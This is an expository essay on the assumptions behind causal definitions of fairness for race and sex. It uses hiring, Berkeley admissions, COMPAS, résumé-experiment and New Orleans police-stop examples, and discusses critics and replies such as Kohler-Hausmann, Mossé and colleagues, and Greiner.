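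Causal inference usually assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, but the versions of "being Black" probably don't. Two people who tick the same box on a form can differ in skin colour, ancestry, upbringing and how strangers classify them. Suppose the employer in the hiring example deducts 5 points only from applicants he recognises as members of the group, and he recognises 80 per cent of them. The average direct effect of membership is then 4 points. In a city where he recognises 40 per cent, it is 2 points, although he is just as prejudiced there. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) explain in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that an analyst who cannot tell the versions apart still estimates an effect, but it is an average over several treatments.

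The comparison group can also have multiple versions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, which studies the COMPAS risk scores, divides defendants into African-Americans and everyone else, so "had this defendant not been Black" refers to an unspecified mixture of other races. Even sex is not always recorded separately. In the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, researchers have to extract it from a column that combines it with marital status.

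Some fairness papers accept the single-version assumption with little argument. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call it "trivially satisfied" because the protected attribute stands in for the treatment. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, consider it "typically satisfied" because race and gender are intrinsic to a person, and think that versions matter more in medicine, where doses vary. These reasons show that each person has one label, but not that everyone with the same label has had the same treatment.

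Epidemiologists have been warier of using race or ethnicity as the exposure. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, conclude that this typically violates consistency. They also examined 15 North American studies of air pollution and health that included race in some role, and found that these rarely explained what an "effect" of race would mean.

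Better data can solve part of the problem. If the records include skin tone, or how the interviewer classified each applicant, an analyst can estimate a separate effect for each version of the treatment. But no data set determines how many versions to distinguish, and an analyst who picks one, such as being recognised as Black by this employer, is asking a narrower question than the one about race.

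Researchers usually pair consistency with the assumption of no interference, which requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome. Rahmattalabi and Xiang imagine a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women in a row. The recruiter might look more kindly on the fourth woman, or might decide that it is time to hire a man. Records of the order in which candidates appeared would help the analyst account for this interference. Interference is harder to handle when the treatment is race from birth, because its effect on a person depends on how many other people share that race and where they live. If everyone were the same race, nobody would be in a racial minority. The analyst therefore has to ask what would happen if one person's race changed while everyone else's stayed the same, which is different from asking what would happen if the whole population had A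 = 1.

### Almost everything comes after conception

The variables in X have to be fixed before the treatment. Adjusting for a post-treatment variable, one the treatment may have changed, can remove the discrimination under investigation from the estimate. Rahmattalabi and Xiang warn about this using the example of a biased job interview. In this invented version of it, the men and women who apply are equally qualified.

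| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Passed the interview | 40 | 60 |
| Got the job | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate among all applicants | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate among those who passed | 50% | 50% |

Men were one and a half times as likely as women to get the job, and the whole difference arose at the interview. An analyst who compares only the people who passed the interview finds no gap.

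Adjusting for the interview can also give the wrong answer about what happened afterwards. Suppose half the candidates in each group are strong and half are ordinary. The interviewers pass 40 women, all strong, and 60 men, of whom 50 are strong and 10 ordinary. A manager then hires 20 of the strong women, 29 of the strong men and one of the ordinary men. Every figure in the table stays the same, but this manager hires 58 per cent of the strong men and only 50 per cent of the strong women. Because the interviewers' bias made the women who passed a stronger group than the men, the manager can be biased against women too and still hire both groups at the same rate.

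Better records would help here. If the company had rated each application before the interview, an analyst could detect the manager's bias by comparing strong female applicants with strong male applicants. Comparing applicants by rating is legitimate because the treatment in this example starts when the company first deals with the applicant.

If the treatment is sex from conception, the ratings are post-treatment as well. Rahmattalabi and Xiang observe that the same is true of almost everything measurable about a person. Without adjusting for any of it, an analyst gets the total effect of sex over a lifetime, including effects through schooling, for which this employer may not be responsible. Adjusting for education and experience removes part of that effect and may introduce new bias, as in the manager's case. Adding more variables doesn't help, because they also describe things that happened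 after conception. The analyst has to change the question, either by choosing a later starting point or by asking about particular causal paths, which also requires assumptions about the mediators.

### Exchangeability, and the hiring example on a second graph

Exchangeability, which many authors call ignorability, requires the potential outcomes to be independent of the attribute among people with the same pre-treatment features:

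Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ A | X

Ignorability is the assumption that, among people with the same pre-treatment covariates, those who have the attribute and those who don't would have had the same outcomes, on average, under the same treatment. When the treatment starts at conception, almost no covariates come before it, so this is close to assuming that nature assigned the attribute at random.

In the original model of the hiring example, being in the group lowers an applicant's qualifications by 10 points. Suppose instead that coming from a poor family causes the 10-point drop. Let W be 1 for applicants from poor families and 0 for everyone else. In these data, every member of the group comes from a poor family and nobody else does, but being in the group did not cause the poverty. The employer's deduction is unchanged.

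First model: Q = 60 − 10A + U, S = Q − 5A

Second model: Q = 60 − 10W + U, S = Q − 5A

Since W equals A for every applicant, the two models produce the same records. In the first model, as before, setting A to 0 raises the hiring score of the applicant with Q = 58 by 15 points. In the second model, the same change leaves the family poor and the qualifications at 58, so the score rises by only 5 points, from 53 to 58. An employer who hired on Q alone would fail a test of counterfactual fairness under the first model and pass it under the second.

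In real data, wealth and race never coincide completely. If both groups include rich and poor families, an analyst who records family wealth can compare applicants who are equally wealthy. But this comparison answers the question only if wealth should stay the same when race changes. The parents' own race may have caused their poverty, but the child's race did not. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the parents' race could also be treated as a sensitive attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, reply that the parents' race is associated with the same family circumstances one generation earlier, and they doubt that going back further generations ever makes the assumption hold. Benmarhnia and colleagues describe the common causes of race and health as diffuse historical and political processes that no data set captures.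 More data therefore can't solve the problem for race until someone decides whether changing a person's race should also change their family history.

### Sex, and who gets into the data

Exchangeability is much more plausible for sex than for race, because sex is more or less random at conception. Fawkes and colleagues accept that it holds at least approximately for birth sex in a whole population, but argue that it fails in most fairness data sets, because those contain only people who applied for something or were selected in some other way.

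An analyst who treats sex as randomised among the applicants in the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues used, for example, has to assume that the men who applied would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied if they had been born female, with results like those of the women who did apply. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have been there if they had been born female.

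Fawkes and colleagues also give the example of a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who reaches the applicant pool despite this disability is probably exceptional, and would have done far better than most applicants without it. A model that assumes exchangeability replaces this person's record with that of an average applicant without the disability, so it fails to correct for the disadvantage.

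They then prove how much selection the usual models can tolerate. Let D = 1 for people in the data set. The models in question assume that nothing causes the sensitive attribute and that the background factors are independent of one another, as almost every model they found in the literature does. Such a model can produce the right counterfactuals only if exchangeability holds among the people with D = 1, which is equivalent to

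P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(D = 1 | A = a′).

So if a person's sex had been different, their chance of being in the data would have to change in the same proportion as the overall inclusion rates for the two sexes. The Adult data set, a collection of 1994 US census records that fairness researchers often use, doesn't meet this condition. A woman in the general population was only an estimated 0.475 times as likely as a man to be in it. But inclusion followed fixed criteria, such as earning more than $100 a year, and any woman in the census who met them was certain to be included. For the equation to hold, the same woman born male would need a probability of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, of being included, which is impossible. No model of the usual kind therefore gets the counterfactuals for sex right on these data.

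A data set that passes this test may still violate the condition. Fawkes and colleagues prefer an argument that the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it, or that the effects of selection cancel out. They show that without such an argument, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity within the data set. This explains much of the dispute over whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are the same. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the models that researchers usually fit, but it need not under the true causal model when selection violates exchangeability.

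For sex, better data could in principle solve the problem. A study that followed everyone from birth, including people who never attended law school, would have no selection to correct for. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis because they are unwilling to assume exchangeability for it even in a whole population.

### How far the verdict depends on the graph

Researchers who don't know the causal graph sometimes try to recover it from the data with causal discovery algorithms, which mostly look for patterns of statistical independence. Several graphs can produce the same pattern. If A and C are independent once B is known, the graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C. Background knowledge rules out many graphs, such as those in which something a person does as an adult causes their sex, but ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs to begin with.

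Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three such algorithms on the same variables from the Adult data. The first graph had an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. The second had a path from sex to salary but none from race. In the third, most arrows had no definite direction, and marital status was the only sensitive attribute with a clear path to salary. A company that wanted to show that race did not affect pay could choose the second graph. Zanna and colleagues stress that a missing path means only that one algorithm did not find it in these variables.

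The size and even the sign of an estimated effect can also change with the causal graph. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, studied gender and death among 299 heart-failure patients. The direct effect of gender was −6.9 per cent on a graph drawn up with a medical expert and +3.2 per cent on a graph from a discovery algorithm. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, so the change of sign is weak evidence by itself. The change in the other variables' roles is stronger evidence, since they were mediators in the expert's graph but all except one were confounders in the algorithm's. It is hard to defend treating variables such as diabetes and smoking as confounders, because they come long after a patient's sex is fixed.

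*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) compares two simulated loan officers who use the German Credit data. Their causal models are identical except that one has an arrow from gender to credit risk. The officer whose model has the arrow approves 24 per cent of women and 83 per cent of men, while the other approves 44 per cent of women and 61 per cent of men. They disagree about 65 of 300 applicants, but they predict credit risk almost equally well, and both do only slightly better than guessing, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model. The arrow's estimated strength was about two standard errors from zero, so a larger sample might well show whether it belongs in the graph, provided the rest of the graph is right.

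Another approach is to report a range instead of a single answer. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* runs a discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of the data, repeats the audit under every resulting graph and reports how much the results vary. In a simulation, assuming that no other variable causes the sensitive attribute cut the average variance of one classifier's scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Also assuming that the attribute has no direct effect on one of the two features cut it to 0.0001, and the audit then found less discrimination. An auditor can therefore get a precise result by assuming more, even if the assumptions are false.

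The COMPAS study uses partial identification, which calculates the range of effects compatible with the data and a given graph, including graphs with hidden confounders. Some of its intervals are too wide to be very useful. For a change from female to male, the indirect effect on the chance of a high risk score is between −6 and +17 percentage points. The interval for race is much narrower. Black defendants were about 25 points more likely than others to get a high score, and the study attributes between 23 and 28 points to spurious associations and none to direct or indirect effects.

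That precision comes from the graph, which has no path from race to the score. COMPAS therefore automatically satisfies counterfactual fairness for race on this graph. It might not if the graph had an arrow from race to prior offences, which Plečko and Bareinboim allow for.

An interval is more informative when it reflects the assumption in dispute. In the hiring example, suppose the analyst doesn't know how much of the 10-point gap in qualifications comes from group membership and how much from family wealth, but assumes that neither raises qualifications. The effect of switching A is then between 5 and 15 points. This range shows that the employer's score is unfair to the group, but not how unfair. Better data on wealth might narrow it. Zanna and colleagues add that no amount of data would resolve some disagreements, such as whether education represents merit or accumulated disadvantage.

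### Positivity when groups don't overlap

Positivity requires that

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

for every value a of the attribute and every combination of features x in the population. Khademi and colleagues state this condition but then explain it as meaning that each value of the attribute has some chance of occurring, which is much weaker. A company can have plenty of male and female applicants and still violate positivity. In Rahmattalabi and Xiang's example, every woman in the pool has a PhD and every man has only a master's degree. No comparison within this pool can separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of having a PhD.

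The second hiring model has the same problem. Exchangeability holds there once the analyst takes account of W, but the data contain no group members from better-off families. Any model of the form

Q = 60 − bA − (10 − b)W + U

fits the records equally well, whatever the value of b. Adding variables to make exchangeability more plausible often makes positivity less plausible, because the more features an analyst takes into account, the fewer people share all of them.

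With race, the gaps in the data often reflect how society is organised. Benmarhnia and colleagues cite research by Messer and colleagues on segregation, poverty and premature birth. Some combinations of race and social status were so rare in that research that the regression estimates rested on little or no data. Messer and colleagues called this "structural confounding" and traced it to segregation that American law had once required. Regression software still produces an estimate in such cases by extending a line from where there are data to where there are none.

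Whether better data would help depends on why the groups don't overlap. If a combination of traits is just uncommon, a larger sample will include some examples. If segregation has nearly eliminated it, the analyst would need data from another place or period, where race may have different effects. Some features, such as having been pregnant, occur in only one sex, so no data would create overlap.

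The usual remedy is to limit the analysis to people who have counterparts in the other group. Khademi and colleagues, for example, match women with similar men and, in most of their methods, discard anyone outside the range where the two groups overlap. The estimated effect then applies only to the smaller population that remains. Women in occupations that employ hardly any men may be excluded, even if discrimination is the reason they work there.

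## Can race or sex be separated from the traits it is said to cause?

An analyst who compares men and women in the same occupation assumes that sex and occupation are separate. Some critics reject this assumption, and better data would not resolve their objection. They argue that much of what race or sex supposedly causes is part of what race or sex is, so no intervention could change only the attribute.

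### Causing and constituting

The argument starts from social construction, the view that a category such as race exists because of how a society classifies and treats people, not because biology divides them into those groups. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes how slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation sorted people in the United States into groups over several centuries and made certain physical features signs of membership. On this view, skin colour is how Americans recognise race, but race itself is the system of expectations and opportunities attached to such signs. Race is still real on this account, just as money is real even though it depends on people accepting it.

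The whole argument depends on the distinction between causing something and being part of what it is, which the banknote also illustrates. A printing press caused the note to exist. Being money, however, consists in being accepted, so people's willingness to accept the note did not cause it to become money at some later moment. Philosophers call this second relation constitutive.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, add that a cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it. For example, a rock hits a window, and then the window breaks. August does not cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere, because August is part of summer by definition. People easily confuse the two relations because both can answer a "why" question. John is Catholic because his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. He is also Catholic because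 he goes to Mass and accepts the Church's teachings, which is what being Catholic consists of.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the direct effect of being Catholic on some decision, and controls for attending Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ. The analyst could draw these as causes or effects of being Catholic, but either graph treats Catholicism as something that exists apart from them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anything recognisable as Catholicism would remain without them. They accept that an individual Catholic, say Clara, can reject the Pope and not have been to Mass since she was six. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would mean something different, and we couldn't assume that an employer would still treat Catholics the same way.

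### Berkeley, and what Pearl's graph assumes

Causal graphs rule out that kind of change in advance by assuming modularity, which means that an analyst can change any one causal mechanism in a model without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on the Berkeley admissions data.

The gap in the six largest departments also appears across the whole graduate school, which in 1973 admitted 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. Here too, the gap largely disappears within departments. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, which lowered their overall admission rate. Among the six largest departments, 825 men and 108 women applied to the least selective, which admitted about 64 per cent of its applicants. 373 men and 341 women applied to the most selective, which admitted about 6 per cent.

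Pearl's graph of the case has an arrow from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third from sex straight to admission. With S for sex, D for department and Y for the admission decision, the equations are

D = f(S)

Y = g(S, D)

Pearl reads the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. One way to measure it is to imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, so that department no longer depends on sex. The analyst then compares the admission rate if every form listed the applicant as male with the rate if every form listed the applicant as female. The comparison works only if the university still responds to an applicant's sex and department as it did before the analyst removed the effect of sex on department choice.

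The graph therefore assumes that sex would mean the same thing, and would affect admissions in the same way, in a world where it had no influence on what people study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree. They call math "a male-y thing" because more men than women apply to study it and the people who make admissions decisions associate it with men. They argue that facts like these are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If women applied to mathematics departments as often as men did, the word "female" on a form would mean something else to the person reading it. A change in f would then change g. Pearl's fuller version of the graph adds career objectives as another effect of sex, but they think these can't be separated from sex either.

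To support the claim, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask why people object to sex discrimination. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law is meant to prevent, because attached earlobes make no difference to the rest of a person's life. If adults steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and society treated them differently in many other ways, the officer's preference would be much more serious. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes a similar point about experiments with fictitious résumés. Researchers compare employers' responses to Greg and Jamal, not Katie and Claire, although an unexplained preference for Katies would be at least as irrational.

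The earlobe example shows that wider social patterns make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, but it does not quite show that those patterns are part of what sex is. Similarly, a crowd makes an insult worse without being part of the insult. Some of the patterns also look like ordinary causes once an analyst specifies when they occurred. The fact that mostly men applied to mathematics departments in 1972 could discourage a woman from applying in 1973, without either fact being part of the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave the full defence of social construction to other writers and do not offer a method for distinguishing a constitutive feature from an effect.

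Even if we reject their theory, Pearl's graph still has the problem Weinberger describes, of too many possible interventions. In the arrow from sex to admission, "sex" can be a word on a form, but in the arrow from sex to department it has to stand for something like growing up as a boy or a girl, because ticking a box marked "male" doesn't change which subject someone wants to study.

The strength of the constitutive objection also depends on how many people the analyst changes. One more woman applying to study mathematics does not alter what mathematics means to an admissions committee. An average effect can be an average of such one-person changes, each made with everyone else left as they were, and modularity is a reasonable assumption for changes that small. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that the result still isn't the effect of sex by itself, because the committee reads the woman's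 form with its usual associations between men and mathematics. That seems right, though a woman who wants to know whether the committee treated her worse than a man probably doesn't need the effect of sex by itself. Their argument is stronger against questions about whole groups, such as how Berkeley would treat women in a world where women and men applied to mathematics at the same rate. That world would differ from ours in the respect that makes sex matter to the committee.

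### What the critics would use instead

Kohler-Hausmann does not think that finding discrimination means isolating the effect of race alone. She describes discrimination as a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and judges. Calling an action "cowardly", for example, judges it and also says what kind of action it was. She defines an action as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of the meanings and practices that make up the category and a moral theory of what is fair given what the category is.

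She illustrates the need for both with an imaginary island. Its upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could hand out capes and sticks at random and find that they make people step aside. But she could not learn from this experiment whether people do so because the pavements are narrow or as an act of submission. To find out, she would have to learn what capes and sticks mean on the island, and who gets the best jobs there. To call the custom unjust, she would also need a view about whether some people should have to give way to others.

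Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers draw constitutive diagrams, which would show the social facts that make up a category, as a diagram of a water molecule shows its atoms. Researchers could then ask a different counterfactual question, about how the meaning of the group would change if one of those facts changed. A diagram for the Berkeley admissions case would include the association between men and mathematics, and people could then argue about whether the university may admit students in ways that rely on that association.

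This would improve the argument about Berkeley, but it would not settle it. Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges that she treats both the account of the category and the moral theory as black boxes, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not supply a finished diagram for sex. A rejected applicant would still have no procedure for finding out whether the admissions committee had discriminated against her. Kohler-Hausmann still thinks that experiments with matched applicants can reveal discrimination, because they show an employer treating groups differently when most people believe the groups deserve the same treatment. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, which extends the objection to perceptions of race, also accepts empirical tests of discrimination but argues that each one rests on a theory of what race is and what treatment is fair.

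### Race as an abstraction

The most developed reply to the critics is *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, by Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard, which accepts their view of race and gender but rejects their conclusion about causal models. It grants that names, dress and schooling can be part of what a person's race or gender is. This goes further than Weinberger, who had already argued that even if race is socially constructed, it need not be identical to the signs by which people recognise it, and that modelling it as a cause makes sense only in some settings.

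Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the objection as follows. Direct discrimination requires that a person's gender cause the worse treatment. In a causal model, setting one variable must never amount to setting another. A model of a résumé experiment has to include both gender, which the experiment is about, and names, which the researchers change. If a name is part of a person's gender, setting one partly sets the other, so no causal model can represent the experiment. They point out that this follows only if gender and names have to appear in the same model, and they put gender and names in separate models, one more detailed than the other.

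Their example is a bird trained to peck at red objects of any shade. It pecks when shown a crimson object. In a detailed, low-level model, the shade causes the pecking, and the shades include crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise. In a simpler, high-level model, the colour causes the pecking, and the only colours are red and blue. Being crimson is one way of being red, not a cause of being red. If both variables were in a single graph, an analyst could set the shade to crimson and the colour to blue, which is impossible. Putting them in separate graphs prevents that combination.

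An alignment, written τ, connects the models by translating low-level values into high-level ones. Here τ turns crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. Almost any translation would count as an alignment, so Mossé and colleagues also require causal consistency. For every intervention I on the low-level model,

τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

where P^I is the probability distribution of the variables after the intervention. On the left, the analyst intervenes in the detailed model and then translates the result. On the right, the analyst translates the intervention first and carries it out in the simple model. Replacing a crimson object with a cyan one, for example, stops the pecking. Translated, this replaces red with blue, which stops the pecking in the simple model too. The high-level model is then an abstraction of the low-level one, and "the bird pecked because the object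 was red" is a proper causal claim. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the condition would fail, since red would have to both cause pecking and not cause it.

Gender works the same way on this account. The low-level model contains features such as a person's name, pronouns, clothing and college, and the alignment specifies which combinations of them make someone a man or a woman. No single feature has to be decisive. If someone who has lived as a man called Andrew takes the name Anne, uses "she", changes how she dresses and enrols at a women's college, she has plausibly changed gender, although the new name alone might not have been enough. Gender causes an outcome if changing a person's gender, by changing features that make it up, changes the outcome.

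This removes the modularity problem as Mossé and colleagues define it, because within each model every variable can take its values independently of the others. It is still impossible to change gender without changing any of the features that constitute it, but that is no more troubling than being unable to change an object from red to blue while it stays crimson.

### Which change counts as a change of race?

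A résumé experiment is a harder case than the bird, because different ways of changing a person's race can have different effects. Mossé and colleagues consider a résumé where the name could change from Greg to Jamal, or the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Suppose a very large experiment finds the following callback rates, which are invented, and the researchers' alignment uses only the name.

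| Name | University | Race under the alignment | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Harvard | White | 12% |
| Greg | Howard | White | 10% |
| Jamal | Harvard | Black | 9% |
| Jamal | Howard | Black | 6% |

A high-level model containing only race and callbacks would need one callback rate for all Black applicants, but the table has two, 9 and 6 per cent, so the model is not an abstraction of the detailed one in the strict sense. A later version of *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* would let the researchers relax the condition and accept small discrepancies. A model with rates of 11 per cent for White applicants and 7.5 per cent for Black applicants is off by at most 1.5 percentage points, and it gives an effect of race of 3.5 points.

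They could also keep the university in the high-level model as a separate qualification. That model is exactly consistent, and in it being Black lowers a Harvard graduate's score by 3 points and a Howard graduate's by 4. But it assumes that having gone to Howard is not part of being Black in the sense that matters to employers. Someone who thinks it is would compare Greg from Harvard with Jamal from Howard and find a difference of 6 points.

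Changing an applicant from White to Black could therefore mean any of several changes to the résumé, with effects ranging from 1 point (from Greg at Howard to Jamal at Harvard) to 6. More applications would not help the researchers choose among these changes, because they already know all four rates. They would have to decide what employers may fairly take into account. If employers may prefer Harvard graduates for their training, the researchers should hold the university constant. If employers mark Howard down because most of its students are Black, holding the university constant hides some of the discrimination. The decision depends partly on why employers prefer Harvard, which is a factual question. But even a complete answer to that question would not show whether an employer may reward an advantage that Black applicants had less chance to acquire.

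Judges face the same choice. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether firing a man for being gay is sex discrimination. The Court described changing "one thing at a time" and compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, sex made the difference. A dissenting opinion objected that these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Comparing a gay man with a lesbian would keep orientation the same, and an employer who fires both would then seem not to discriminate by sex. Each comparison changes the employee's sex and keeps a different trait fixed, so a court can't choose between them just by following the instruction to change one thing.

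In the Berkeley admissions data, the gap between men and women is 9 percentage points overall and roughly zero within departments. If choice of department is only an effect of sex, both can be variables in the same graph, and comparing men and women within departments is a sensible way to look for bias in admissions decisions. If choice of department is part of what sex is, a change of sex can include a change of department, and the 9-point gap is closer to the relevant effect, provided that nothing else explains it. The two-level approach lets us state this disagreement exactly but does not resolve it.

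In the later version of their paper, Mossé and colleagues leave aside which interventions matter morally, and say that their framework can accommodate any theory of what constitutes gender. Their reply is therefore compatible with Kohler-Hausmann's two requirements. Her account of what makes up the category becomes the alignment, and her moral theory guides the choice of which low-level change to study. But the conclusion that discrimination cannot be a causal matter fails, because once researchers have written down an alignment and chosen a comparison, they can find out by experiment how an employer responds to it. Critics can then challenge the alignment or the comparison directly, which is harder to do when a graph just contains a variable called "race".

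The framework also needs a list of more basic features from which to build race, gender or class. The later version acknowledges the view that these three partly constitute one another, in which case there may be no such list. This is not much of an obstacle for a résumé, because the employer sees only what is on the page, but a model of someone's whole life has no such natural limit.

The reply is also weaker against the version of modularity that concerns mechanisms. An alignment describes how features such as names and colleges make up race or gender in one society at one time. Changing a single résumé doesn't change that society, so the alignment stays valid. A large enough change to the position of a whole group could alter what the features mean, and then both the alignment and the employer's responses would have to change. Kohler-Hausmann raises this difficulty about a proposal to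 estimate how much of the health gap between Black and White Americans would remain if both groups had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth. She asks why anyone should expect the relationship between race and health to stay the same in a society so different from ours.

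## What changes when the treatment is a decision-maker's perception?

An employer who rejects an applicant has usually seen only a form and perhaps a face. James Greiner, a law professor, and Donald Rubin, the statistician whose model Holland used, therefore propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) that researchers study the race or sex a decision-maker perceives instead of a person's actual race or sex. The unit of study becomes one decision-maker dealing with one case. The treatment is the perceived attribute, and it starts when the decision-maker first perceives it.

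### Perception as a mediator

In the hiring example, the equation S = Q − 5A skips a step. The employer cannot respond to an applicant's group membership directly. He responds to what he believes about it, which he infers from a signal such as a name, an accent or a photograph. With N for the signal and P for the perceived attribute, the fuller graph has two paths:

A → N → P → S

A → Q → S

The employer's equation becomes S = Q − 5P, so perception is a mediator. Intervening on P removes the arrow from N to P but changes nothing earlier, including the applicant's schooling. For the applicant with Q = 58, whom the employer recognises as a member of the group, setting P to 0 raises the score from 53 to 58, while setting A to 0 would raise it to 68. The perception therefore accounts for 5 points of the 15-point total effect of A.

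Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, gives two reasons for using the perception as the treatment instead of the trait. Perceptions can vary even when the trait can't. For example, a company could cover the names on its application forms. A perception can also begin after birth, so much of what researchers know about a person can come before the treatment.

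Treating perception as the cause also helps with the problem of versions. The average direct effect of membership differed between two cities only because the employer recognised more of the group's members in one, while the effect of being recognised is 5 points in both. Some versions remain, because an employer may react differently to a name than to a face. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that changing the postcode on a résumé would give a different result from changing the name.

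It doesn't matter much that nobody would want to change a juror's perceptions as a policy. Greiner writes in *The Goal of Causal Inference* that an economist who evaluates a training programme is deciding whether to offer it, whereas a court that finds an effect of perceived race wants to remedy that effect, perhaps by compensating the victim.

### Before and after the first perception

The moment when a decision-maker first perceives the trait separates pre-treatment from post-treatment variables, so the division depends on whose perception the analyst is studying. In *Causal Inference in Civil Rights Litigation*, Greiner (2008) asks, among other questions, whether the race of a murder victim affects a jury's decision to impose the death penalty. A prosecutor has usually learned the victim's race long before the jurors do, so a variable determined between those two moments is post-treatment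 in a study of the prosecutor but pre-treatment in a study of the jurors.

| | Studying the prosecutor | Studying the jury |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's criminal record | before | before |
| The police account of the killing | before | before |
| The decision to seek a death sentence | after | before |
| The jurors' view of how brutal the killing was | after | after |

Suppose prosecutors seek death sentences more often when the victim is White. An analyst studying prosecutors would count this as discrimination, but one studying juries would take it as given and examine only how jurors decided the cases that reached them. Greiner used this approach to reanalyse data from the Baldus study, a well-known investigation of race and capital punishment in Georgia.

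Steven Willborn and Ramona Paetzold, two critics of Greiner's approach, objected that years of education might not be a safe pre-treatment variable, because an employer may value a man's education more than a woman's. Greiner (2010) replies in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal* that this confuses the number of years with how much the employer values them. The number of years is fixed before the employer meets the applicant, so the analyst should compare men and women with equal schooling. How much the employer values those years is determined afterwards, and adjusting for it would be like adjusting for lung cancer in a study of whether smoking kills. A supervisor's evaluation scores also come afterwards, so the analyst should not adjust for them either. If equally qualified men earn more than women at a firm, that is evidence of discrimination even if nobody knows whether the supervisor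 marks women down or the firm undervalues their education.

Greiner also recommends forming the comparable groups of men and women before looking at their salaries. This makes it harder for expert witnesses, who work for one side in a lawsuit, to choose, even unconsciously, the method that favours their client.

This approach needs an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that it works for a sentencing jury or a firm facing a lawsuit, but not for "the public" or all employers in the United States, because they have no single moment of first perception. He accepts that it therefore can't be used to study the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or of a candidate's race on elections. Weinberger considers the requirement too strict, because a researcher who sends out résumés and counts the replies doesn't need to know how many people sat on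 each hiring committee. That is true of an experiment, where the researcher controls what is on the résumé and when it arrives. But with ordinary records, an analyst needs to know when the perception began to tell which variables are safe to adjust for.

### Choosing the moment: police stops in New Orleans

Rahmattalabi and Xiang bring this approach into machine learning. They define causal parity as

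E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0,

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the decisions a person would receive under the two perceptions. The definition applies to one decision-maker's perception at one stated time. A stricter version requires the average effect to be zero within every group of people who share the same pre-treatment features.

They also revisit the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. Their causal versions of these criteria compare a world where the decision-maker perceives everyone as male with one where he perceives everyone as female. They prove that a single classifier can satisfy both causal criteria if causal parity holds, because the two worlds contain the same people and, under causal parity, have the same rate of favourable decisions. This result does not help an auditor who has to compare actual men with actual women whose success rates differ.

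Where post-treatment variables exist, Rahmattalabi and Xiang estimate what they would have been instead of holding them constant. For example, if a biased interview comes before a hiring decision, an analyst first fits a model that predicts the interview score from the application and the candidate's perceived gender, then uses it to estimate the score each candidate would have received if perceived as the other gender. A second model predicts the hiring decision from the application, the score and the perceived gender. The analyst enters the estimated score and the switched gender into this model to estimate the decision the candidate would have received. To train a fairer classifier, Rahmattalabi and Xiang use the decisions everyone would have received if perceived as members of a baseline group, such as men.

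The main case study applied the method to vehicle stops of Black and White drivers in New Orleans, using records from after 2017. It estimated the effect of perceived race from two starting points.

| Perception changes | Outcome | Rate if perceived as Black, minus rate if perceived as White |
|---|---|---|
| before the search decision | search | 5.5 points |
| before the search decision | officer finds contraband | 1.5 points |
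| before the search decision | arrest | 8.2 points |
| before the arrest decision | arrest | 3.9 points |

Moving the starting point from the search to the arrest cuts the estimated effect on arrests by more than half. With the later starting point, the search and anything it found count as facts about the driver, even if the officer searched because of race.

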